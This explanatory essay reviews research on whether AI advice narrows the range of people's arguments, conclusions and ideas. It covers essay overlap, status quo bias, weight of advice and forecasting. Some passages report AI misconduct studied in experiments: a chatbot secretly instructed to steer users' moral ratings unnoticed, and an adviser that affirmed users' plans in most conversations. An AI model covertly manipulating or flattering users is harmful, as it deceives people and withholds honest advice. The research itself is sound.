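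| Closing test | Which choice would you regret more in ten years? | Who depends on you being nearby? |

The row on dividing the question may matter because Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people who estimate probabilities tend to spread them evenly over whatever categories they are given. If readers treat headings the same way, work will get more attention under three headings than under one.

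The considerations a balanced answer lists depend on what the model treats as important, so it matters whether models agree about importance more than people do. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, tested this with 120 web documents in which readers had highlighted passages for their own purposes. They had 18 models rank every sentence by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, with 14 chosen by each reader or model, two readers shared about 4.1 choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, two leading models from rival companies, shared 8.7.

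Much of that overlap is due to position and length, since any two readers or models that favour early, short sentences will often agree without sharing a view of the content. Allowing for this, the two readers shared 0.6 sentences more than expected and the two models 2.8. That pair of models was unusually close, and the median for all pairs of models works out at about 1.3. Nakayashiki and Watanabe note that their method also exaggerated the gap, because it used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights, which readers don't rank. Applying the readers' procedure to the two models halved the gap, but they still agreed about three times as much as two readers did. The models had also all received the same instruction, while the readers had received none. Ranking sentences and choosing what to raise with someone who has a job offer are different tasks, but both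 depend on judging what matters, and the models seem to agree on that more than readers do.

Arguments can also be lost before a model writes its answer, if it works from text that other models have summarised. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran texts through chains of 100 requests to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each asking it to pass on the important parts. Where a text held competing viewpoints, the strong arguments survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. Few texts are summarised a hundred times, but when the researchers tracked the facts in a short news article, most of the losses came in the first twenty steps.

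Arguing both sides with equal force is also hard for a model. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that people had already classed as strong or weak, and most of the models did not reliably tell them apart. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models were more persuasive on the side they already leaned towards, but a model judge rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and better supported. An answer can therefore be balanced in persuasiveness but uneven in rated quality, or the reverse.

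### An even split of sides, and half the arguments

The most direct evidence on shared considerations comes from *Argument Collapse*, which compares published opinion essays with essays that models wrote on the same questions. The human essays come from two collections. Room for Debate, a former *New York Times* feature, invited several writers to answer one question, and the study uses 1,039 essays from 195 of its debates, with a median length of 352 words. The other 448 essays, about three times as long, come from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, wrote 23,381 essays under three conditions:

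- **Vanilla:** the model receives only the question and writes one essay per request.
- **Diversified:** the model writes a set of essays in a single response, as many as there were human writers, with instructions to vary the claims, support and structure as widely as possible.
- **Position-guided:** the model receives one human writer's main argument, tone and a short anonymous biography, and writes an essay from that person's perspective.

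The researchers used another model to extract each essay's main argument and to judge whether pairs of arguments from the same debate substantially overlapped. On 100 test pairs, its judgement matched that of each of two human annotators 93% of the time. An argument counts as unique if nothing else in its group overlaps with it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the study calculates the share of unique arguments to expect in a sample of m:

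U_m = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the size of the group, d_i is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each term is the probability that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches. With nine writers and a sample size of m = 5, an argument without a match scores 1. An argument with one match scores 0.5, because four writers drawn from the other eight miss that match half the time.

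In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' in the vanilla condition. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument. Others wrote that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that rigid control is futile because peace comes from accepting life's messiness.

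The 3.4% comes from comparing one representative argument from each of the five models, so it shows only how often the models' typical answers coincide. The human figure may be higher than it would be for ordinary people, because editors who want a debate have good reason to invite writers who disagree.

The models' essays resembled the human essays much more in how often they took each side than in which arguments they covered. On the 97 debates with two clear sides, 49.7% of human essays supported the proposition, compared with 56.1% of vanilla essays and 49.6% of diversified essays. But across all the *New York Times* debates, a typical model's diversified essays covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini.

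More variety didn't solve this. Gemini's diversified arguments were unique 82% of the time, well above the human rate, but they still missed 45% of what people had said. Depending on the model, between 40% and 52% of the diversified arguments matched nothing the human writers had written. Some of these may be good ideas, but the study measured only variety, not quality.

A second panel of human writers might well miss half of the first panel's arguments, so a model that covers only half may be doing less badly than it seems. If 65.3% of human arguments are unique in a sample of five, then four other writers reproduce a given writer's argument only about 35% of the time. But each new panel would probably miss a different half, whereas a model that keeps returning to the same arguments will leave a thousand users missing the same ones. Pooling the diversified essays of all five models recovered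 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Any new group of writers would also find the common arguments more easily, though.

Answers can also share the reasons they give for a position. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% for vanilla model essays and 22.9% for diversified ones. Even when one model wrote from the perspectives of different human writers, only 18.4% of its supporting points were unique. People tended to cite particular cases, such as Hurricane Sandy in a debate about flood protection, while the models relied on general principles and hedged statements. Essays can share an order and an ending too. The models' essays moved straight from a supporting paragraph to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people.

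Training on ratings may reinforce this shared framing. In the study, six automated evaluators, including two reward models, compared essays that made common arguments with essays that made unique ones. Each evaluator favoured the common arguments in roughly 60% to 75% of debates.

Each of these essays defends a position rather than giving a balanced answer. But if a balanced answer draws its points for and against from the same stock of arguments, it will leave out the same ones, even though it presents both sides.

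### Which solutions gain and lose prominence

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which ideas post-training promotes or suppresses. They asked eight families of open models about climate change and compared the versions from before and after post-training. The prompts asked for one sentence on, for example, the most promising solution to the climate crisis. They used 64 wordings, collected 50 answers to each, and sorted keywords from the answers into 48 topics.

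Mentions of renewable energy increased the most. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for the smaller base models. A 45-fold increase in odds would, for example, raise the share of answers mentioning it from 10% to about 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less common. A typical base model answer described a transformation of society that began with climate justice, while a typical post-trained model answer recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

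Newer commercial models, including small, fast versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Grok, mostly continued the pattern and mentioned economic and political change even less. But they brought up nuclear power much more often than the post-trained open models did, and they also brought up carbon pricing more often. So the favoured solutions can change from one generation to the next, and any change affects everyone who uses the new model.

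The same method gave similar results for poverty and homelessness. Post-training made universal basic income and job retraining more prominent, and made reforms to pensions and landlords' practices less prominent. An answer could weigh basic income fairly against retraining without mentioning proposals to change the rules for landlords.

However, asking for the single best solution in one sentence forces a model to choose, and a model that leads with renewable energy might also cover economic reform in a longer reply. The study therefore shows which ideas models put first more than which ones they would omit from a full answer. A base model's mix of topics is also not a standard for good advice. Renewable energy may deserve most of the attention it gets, in which case part of the narrowing is an improvement.

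Peter and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they had the commercial models list 15 ideas, revise the list to make the ideas bolder and more distinct, and then answer the original question in one sentence. This made renewable energy and energy efficiency less dominant, but most answers still left out economic and socio-technical change, and clean transport appeared less often. The second remedy was ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions. Its mix of topics was closest to that of the base models, though it too underplayed alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialised models instead of a few general ones. One specialised model in one field is weak evidence for that, and if everyone with a climate question used ClimateGPT, they would still share a framing.

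### The option already in place

A question can also introduce a framing by indicating which option already exists. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people choose an option more often when it is described as the status quo. One of their tasks was to divide a safety budget between highways and cars. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated this task with five models and found a considerable preference for the existing division, which was weakest in GPT-4o.

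Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested for this in advice, in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the part on policy. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios in which cutting emissions conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented each case once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 responses. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would lose 1% of their emissions savings. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises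 keeping it.

On average, the chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so switching to another company's product would not have changed much. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reported that the chatbots favored existing policies whether those policies helped or harmed the climate. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of this preference.

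Some preference for an existing policy is reasonable, because repeal has costs and the people who adopted the policy may have known something the question leaves out. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) removed these reasons by telling models that the status-quo label was random and that switching cost nothing, and several of the effects were then small. The models may therefore be treating "already in place" as information, as a cautious human adviser would. But that doesn't explain the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) also found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, and which people did not share. Rephrasing a moral question so that "no" meant the opposite could therefore reverse the advice, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral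 advice*.

A preference for the status quo, unlike a preference for one side, would make advice more alike within each place but leave it different between places. People in a town with car-free streets would tend to hear reasons to keep them, while people in a town without them would tend to hear reasons not to create any. The car recommendations in the Waterloo study fit this pattern. Chatbots suggested electric vehicles more often to users from Norway than to users from Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

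### When one list moves different people the same way

It doesn't follow that a shared list of considerations leads everyone to the same conclusion, because people can read the same reason and draw opposite lessons from it. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in their 2007 review *Framing Theory*, describe an opinion as a weighted sum, which makes it possible to work out when this happens. For the job offer, let v_ik be how strongly consideration k counts for person i, from −1 (entirely for staying) to +1 (entirely for going), and let w_ik be the share of attention it gets. Person i's leaning is

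L_i = Σ w_ik v_ik

Now suppose an answer makes one consideration more prominent, so that it takes an extra share s of everyone's attention and everything else shrinks in proportion. The new leaning is

L_i′ = (1 − s) L_i + s v_ik

The change is s(v_ik − L_i). A person moves towards going if the consideration favours going more strongly than their present leaning does, and towards staying if it favours going less strongly. So a shared emphasis moves everyone the same way only if v_ik is above L_i for everyone or below it for everyone.

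Suppose s is 0.25, and 500 people start at +0.2 and 500 at −0.2, so the variance is 0.04. Anyone who ends above zero takes the job.

| How people rate the consideration | New leanings | Take : decline | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates it +0.8 | +0.35, +0.05 | 1,000 : 0 | 0.0225 |
| Those leaning towards going rate it +0.8, the rest −0.8 | +0.35, −0.35 | 500 : 500 | 0.1225 |
| Half of each group rate it +0.8, the other half −0.8 | +0.35, +0.05, −0.05, −0.35 | 500 : 500 | 0.0625 |

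Higher pay could produce the first row, since almost everyone counts it in favour of going. Living far from one's parents could produce the second if those who want to go are keen to get away and those who want to stay dread the distance. The two groups would then move further apart after reading the same sentence. In the third row, half of the thousand people change their minds, but they do so because of their own values and in equal numbers each way.

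When an answer raises several considerations equally, their average replaces v_ik. A list with one reason on each side can therefore still move people toward one choice. If everyone rates the reason for taking the job at +0.8 and the reason for staying at −0.4, the average is +0.2. Someone who began at −0.05 would end at about +0.01 and take the job. If the two reasons cancel exactly, nobody switches.

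Among other simplifications, the model assumes that readers accept the emphasis they are given, but someone who had already thought hard about pay would have a much smaller s. The model does fit the disease problem, where nearly everyone values saving lives and a change of wording changed which option the majority chose. It also suggests that framings based on widely shared feelings, such as fear of loss or regret, are more likely to make people's conclusions alike than framings that involve contested values.

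Experiments on people offer partial support. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), published by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, a large representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Some people read that the layout was planned and others that it was already in place. Those who read that it was planned rated it lower, and this effect was larger than that of being a cyclist or a regular driver. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that conversations with a voice model moved opinions on feminism in one direction, even though the model had not been instructed to persuade.

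But both results are average shifts, and an average can move a long way while some people shift the other way. To distinguish the rows of the table, an experiment would have to first measure what people value, then assign the framings at random and report the shift separately for people with different values. Under the model, ending the job offer answer with a question about regret should produce something close to the first row if most people find missed chances easier to regret. A question about who depends on the reader being nearby should produce something closer to the third row, because people's answers differ.

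## What people conclude after consulting the same model

How much a shared answer narrows people's views depends on the weight of advice, the fraction of the way each person moves towards the answer. To measure this fraction, psychologists ask someone for a first estimate, A, show them a recommendation, R, and then ask for a final estimate, B:

w = (B − A) / (R − A)

Someone who is first 40% sure of accepting a job, reads advice that amounts to 80% and ends up 52% sure has moved 30% of the way towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.3. That is the typical average in such experiments, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, so people usually stay closer to their own first judgement than to the advice.

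If everyone had a weight of exactly 0.3, shared advice would cut the variance of their views by about half, since (1 − 0.3)² is 0.49. But the same paper warns that an average can hide a mixture of strategies, and the mixture matters a great deal for the spread. When weights differ between people but have no connection with their first views, the variance after everyone reads the same advice y is

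Var(Z) = E[(1 − w)²] Var(X) + Var(w) (μ − y)²

where μ is the average first view. Now let 30% of people adopt the advice completely while 70% ignore it. The average weight is still 0.3, but the variance becomes 0.70 Var(X) + 0.21 (μ − y)². If the advice matches the average opinion, the variance falls by only 30%. If the advice is more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the average opinion, the variance rises, because the group has split into followers and non-followers. So the average weight of advice doesn't reveal whether a population has become more alike.

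### What makes people follow advice

*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes people's reluctance to revise their first judgement to a combination of confidence in that judgement and low trust in the advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same pattern with AI. Participants estimated from photographs the probability that the person shown was over 21. Each extra 10 points of confidence in their own judgement, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with a weight on the AI about 0.03 lower, and each extra 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy with a weight about 0.03 higher. These are correlations, so something else about confident people could explain part of them.

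Expertise and prior views also matter, though the evidence is less clear. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise seemed more susceptible to the AI's influence. Those who began further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. They also had more room to move, so they didn't necessarily give the advice more weight.

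People with extreme views may not move at all. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 participants talk to chatbots with a political stance. The transcripts showed signs that moderates were the easiest to convince, and that people with stronger views could become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. Such a chatbot would draw moderates towards its own position and leave people at the opposite extreme where they were.

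Much less is known about how the stakes of a decision affect people's reliance on advice. Most of these experiments use hypothetical choices or small sums, so they can't show whether people rely less on advice when deciding whether to move their family.

### Balanced advice compared with one-sided advice

The ideal experiment would give people balanced advice, one-sided advice or none, and then compare how widely their conclusions differ. Hardly any come close. Those that include a balanced or neutral adviser mostly report averages, or how many people changed their minds.

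In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss, each with one of three chatbots, whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The first chatbot answered each point a student made with an argument for it and an argument against it, the second always disagreed, and the third always agreed. All three ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. Nine of the 29 students who talked to the balanced chatbot changed their stated position (31%), compared with 16 of the 27 who talked to the one that disagreed (59%) and 9 of the 27 who talked to the one that agreed (33%).

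Song and colleagues had expected balance to produce little or no change, so 31% is a surprise. But every student talked to some chatbot, and a few might have changed position just by thinking about the topic on their own. The figure also doesn't show which way students moved. In a group of 29 that began split 15 to 14, nine people changing sides could leave the split almost the same if they crossed in both directions, or make it 24 to 5 if all nine joined the larger side.

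*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that even a neutral model can move people's opinions in one direction. The researchers chose obscure political topics, so that participants would be forming an opinion for the first time, and randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Opinions generally shifted toward the model's slant. Unexpectedly, people who used the neutral model also shifted in a liberal direction, so the liberal model could add little on some topics. The neutral model may have had a slant that its designers missed, or people may have learned what the proposals involved and preferred the liberal side, in which case the shift doesn't indicate a fault in the advice.

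*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment from May 2023 in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with reasons. Participants considered the bridge dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some read ChatGPT's recommendation with its reasons, and others read only the recommendation. ChatGPT has since stopped recommending either choice on this dilemma. But if a recommendation without reasons can influence people, a closing line that merely sounds like a recommendation might outweigh several balanced paragraphs before it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

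Studies of political polarization come closer to measuring the spread of conclusions, because that spread narrows when two camps move towards each other. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who wrote arguments for their own side moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side if they did so in dialogue with an AI than if they worked without one. When people had to argue for the side they opposed, the AI made no such difference. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot took the side of one party and then defied expectations by disagreeing with people from that party or agreeing with people from the other. The paper reports that these conversations reduced polarization, which it defines as covering hostility between the parties, how far apart people think the parties are, and people's own positions on the issues.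 Only the last concerns the spread of conclusions, since people can grow friendlier to their opponents without changing their minds.

### A chatbot that pulls both sides to the middle

The published results of one small experiment are detailed enough to estimate a change in the spread of people's ratings. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of the scenarios with a chatbot. It had secret instructions to argue for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, which would draw ratings towards the middle of the scale.

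The table covers the 26 people who had ratings on both sides of the midpoint and returned two weeks later. The last row combines the published figures by adding the square of half the gap to the average of the two variances.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ratings that began below 5 (standard deviation) | 3.19 (0.90) | 4.44 (1.63) | 4.67 (2.02) |
| Average of ratings that began above 5 (standard deviation) | 7.49 (0.76) | 7.10 (0.99) | 6.97 (1.18) |
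| Gap between the averages | 4.30 | 2.66 | 2.30 |
| Combined variance | 5.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The low ratings moved more than two-thirds of the way to the midpoint straight after the conversation, while the high ones moved only about a sixth of the way. Overall variance fell by about a third, then rose slightly because people within each group came to differ more, even though the two averages kept approaching each other. Differences within each group would grow if some participants followed the chatbot and others didn't, as in the mixture of weights above.

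Part of the widening is an artefact, since sorting ratings by whether they began above or below 5 guarantees that each group starts out fairly narrow. The low and high ratings also concern different scenarios, so the combined variance measures the spread of moral ratings in general, not how much people disagree about one act. Still, the experiment shows why an average shift is a poor guide. With the control chatbot, which discussed other topics, average ratings barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they apparently didn't notice that one was steering them.

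### Advisers that adapt to the user

A model that gives researchers the same answer every time may give much more varied answers in conversations with real people. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

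When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 queries. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Its suggestions also varied slightly more from person to person than theirs did, with a standard deviation of £18.40 against £16.30. Anyone who had measured only the diversity of its direct answers would have expected it to push everyone strongly towards generosity.

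The advice had no detectable effect on the average donation, which was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, although participants rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Maier and colleagues tested for differences in the average donation, not in how widely donations varied, but their results suggest that people largely kept their differences. Among those who received advice, the amount they first had in mind accounted for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave, after adjusting for the type of adviser.

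The AI affirmed what the user was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. An adviser that agrees with everybody preserves the diversity of people's conclusions well, but its advice is less useful because it leaves their first thoughts unexamined.

Tailoring answers to each user can also make conclusions more alike. In the stock-ranking experiment, Rahman and colleagues let the AI tailor its arguments to some participants' circumstances and values while keeping the evidence and the recommended ranking the same. The share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching the AI's speaking style to the user's personality had no reliable effect. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as any more correct or trustworthy.

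Rahman and colleagues had the AI argue for different rankings with different people, so it didn't push the whole group in one direction. A public chatbot that always argued for the same ranking would push all its users towards the same stocks, even though each would read a different text built around their own life. Rahman and colleagues point to an example from OpenAI's launch of a personal finance feature for ChatGPT in June 2026. OpenAI showed a generic answer about saving money next to one that used the person's salary and location, and both recommended spending less and automating savings. That advice is probably sound for most people, which is why tailoring didn't change it.

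### Writing and ideas

AI writing assistants can change people's opinions without offering any advice. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people took part, on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and others with one that suggested text against it. In a survey afterwards, participants' own opinions had moved towards their assistant's side. Together, the two assistants could have increased disagreement. Such shifts make a population's opinions more alike when everyone uses the same assistant.

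*Reactive Writers*, a later paper on how this happens, reports that people who write with an AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead assess and elaborate on whatever the AI suggests. Their views may still differ, but they develop them from the same suggestions.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) makes the broadest case for concern. It argues that models narrow the way people use language, the perspectives they take and the way they reason. The review appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026 as an opinion paper, according to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. In one study the review cites, Indian participants used a model to help them write about subjects such as food. Their essays became more like those of Americans and lost references to local rituals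 and symbols. In another, people produced more ideas, and more elaborate ones, with ChatGPT, but the ideas varied less across the group.

The review is persuasive about text but less so about what people believe. Much of its evidence concerns what models write by themselves or what people write with a model's help. Two people can hand in similar essays while holding different opinions. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects on thinking as an open question, because nobody has followed users for long enough.

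Early studies of creative work suggested that using AI makes people's output more similar. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled the research available at the time and found that groups working with AI produced less diverse ideas than groups without it, by about 0.86 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). That estimate rests on only six comparisons with 1,017 participants in total.

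Other experiments found no such loss, or even a gain. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people in over 40 countries to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire. Before answering, participants saw examples from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas became more different from one another, though no more creative. Seeing only a few AI examples had no effect. Participants saw the AI ideas only in passing and had no assistant, so the result may not apply to people who ask a chatbot for help.

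The follow-up to Doshi and Hauser's experiment, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), gave the AI different personas to vary its input. Stories no longer became more alike, and writers who received one plot idea from the AI produced a more varied set than writers who received none. The study was small, and the paper presents the result as a proof of concept.

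Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, used more recent models and measured both quality and diversity. They analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants with different roles. For argumentative essays, one of the two raised counterarguments and the other focused on logic and evidence. Using one assistant improved the essays by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and using two improved them by 0.23. The average similarity between the ideas in different people's essays was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

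Using one assistant therefore made people's ideas slightly more alike, even though Kumar and colleagues had randomly given each person in that group either Claude or ChatGPT, so the group already drew on both models. People with two assistants used both models in separate roles, and the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the separate roles helped. The difference between using one assistant and two also fell just short of statistical significance. Writers with two assistants more often reported feeling overwhelmed or confused.

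### Letting an agent choose

People increasingly let AI agents make choices for them, which amounts to a weight of advice of 1. *The Basic B*** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects two kinds of variety. Distinctiveness is how far a person's choices differ from what most people choose. Diversity, as the paper uses the term, is how widely one person's choices range. Someone who watches only obscure Westerns has very distinctive tastes but very little diversity.

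In their controlled experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. AI agents then picked the same number of items from the same catalogues. A generic agent was given no information about the person, while a personalised one was given a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history. The table shows how much the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations.

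| Agent | Distinctiveness from other people | Spread across topics | Dissimilarity of the items one person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalised | +0.74 | No clear difference | −0.18 |

The generic agent's selections were wide-ranging but very conventional. The personalised agent's selections were more unusual than people's own, but the items within each selection were more alike. Results were less favourable to personalisation in an earlier study of 1,000 Facebook users, in which Matz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between pairs of pages that each user already followed. Compared with random picks, both agents favoured popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one, and both narrowed the range of topics.

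Matz and colleagues based distinctiveness on how popular each item was, so it only indirectly measures how much people differ. If every agent recommended the same little-known film, everyone would score as distinctive. Even with personalised agents, people with unconventional tastes were generally no more likely than anyone else to get an unconventional selection, unless the agent had seen their actual choices in that domain.

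The result most relevant to advice is one that Matz and colleagues treat as a preliminary check. The researchers let people choose from all 150 items in the catalogue, arranged at random, in an order set by a generic ChatGPT, or in an order that ChatGPT had tailored to the person. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse people's choices were. The large effects appeared when the agent chose, and mostly vanished when people chose from options the model had arranged. This is a reason to be careful about treating results on delegation as evidence about advice, although browsing for films is very different from deciding about a job, and a sorted list is a weaker influence than a conversation.

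### Forecasters after ChatGPT

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments lasting minutes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find evidence from people using models in their own time. It uses Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast. Forecasting makes a good test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, and because shared errors don't cancel out when a group averages its judgements.

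Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

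That figure probably overstates how much the models share. Two models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. For example, suppose two people guess at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If half the questions resolve as yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's guesses have a variance of 0.0625, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions, scored the same way. The models' average error is better evidence of a common fault, since all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

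These errors may not have originated with the models. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas and found that, before ChatGPT, the community's errors correlated strongly with the models' (0.87). On technology questions, the community overestimated by 25.0 points and the models by 24.9. This is probably because the models learned from the same writing that shaped people's expectations. After ChatGPT's launch the correlation was −0.28, so people's errors had not grown more like the models'. With only five subject areas, and as few as six questions in one of them, neither correlation is reliable, and the change between them was not statistically significant.

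To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts did move towards what the models would say, with a correlation of 0.20. But both could have been moving towards the truth as news came in, so Spiro estimated

shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

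The term β₂ measures any pull from the models beyond the pull of the truth. Its estimated value was 0.023, with a confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If a model's forecast was 20 points above the community's, the estimated pull towards the model would be less than half a point, with an interval from about half a point away from the model to about a point and a half towards it.

Spiro detected no transmission, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. An effect might also not show because the later forecasts date from soon after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and the models whose pull Spiro measured didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for the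 best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to one.

Spiro also found no fall in variance after the launch (p = 0.94). But this test compared how widely the community's forecasts varied across the 179 questions. Each forecast is a median of many people's estimates, and a median can stay the same while those estimates move closer together.

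## When shared advice makes a group wiser and when it does not

Shared advice can improve every individual forecast on a site like Metaculus and still make the combined forecast worse. This follows from an identity that Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

Let θ be the true value, s_i person i's estimate, and c the average of n estimates. Each person's error has two parts, s_i − θ = (s_i − c) + (c − θ). Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone gives

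(1/n) Σ (s_i − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (s_i − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(c − θ) × (1/n) Σ (s_i − c)

The last term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives Page's identity:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (s_i − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (s_i − c)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, applies this to Francis Galton's report of a fair where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The average squared error was 2,956.0, so a typical guess was off by about 54 pounds. The variance was 2,955.4. The group's squared error was therefore 0.6, so the average of the guesses was off by less than a pound.

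*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) cautions that more varied estimates imply a more accurate group only when comparing groups with the same average individual error, and that adding diversity often raises that error. For example, a guess that the ox weighs ten tons adds a lot of variance without making the group more accurate. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, also stresses that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the identity. If every individual is exactly right, the group must be right too, but no amount of variance can guarantee that.

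Good advice lowers the average individual error, and shared advice usually lowers the variance as well. The group gains only if the average error falls by more than the variance does.

### How many independent judges a crowd contains

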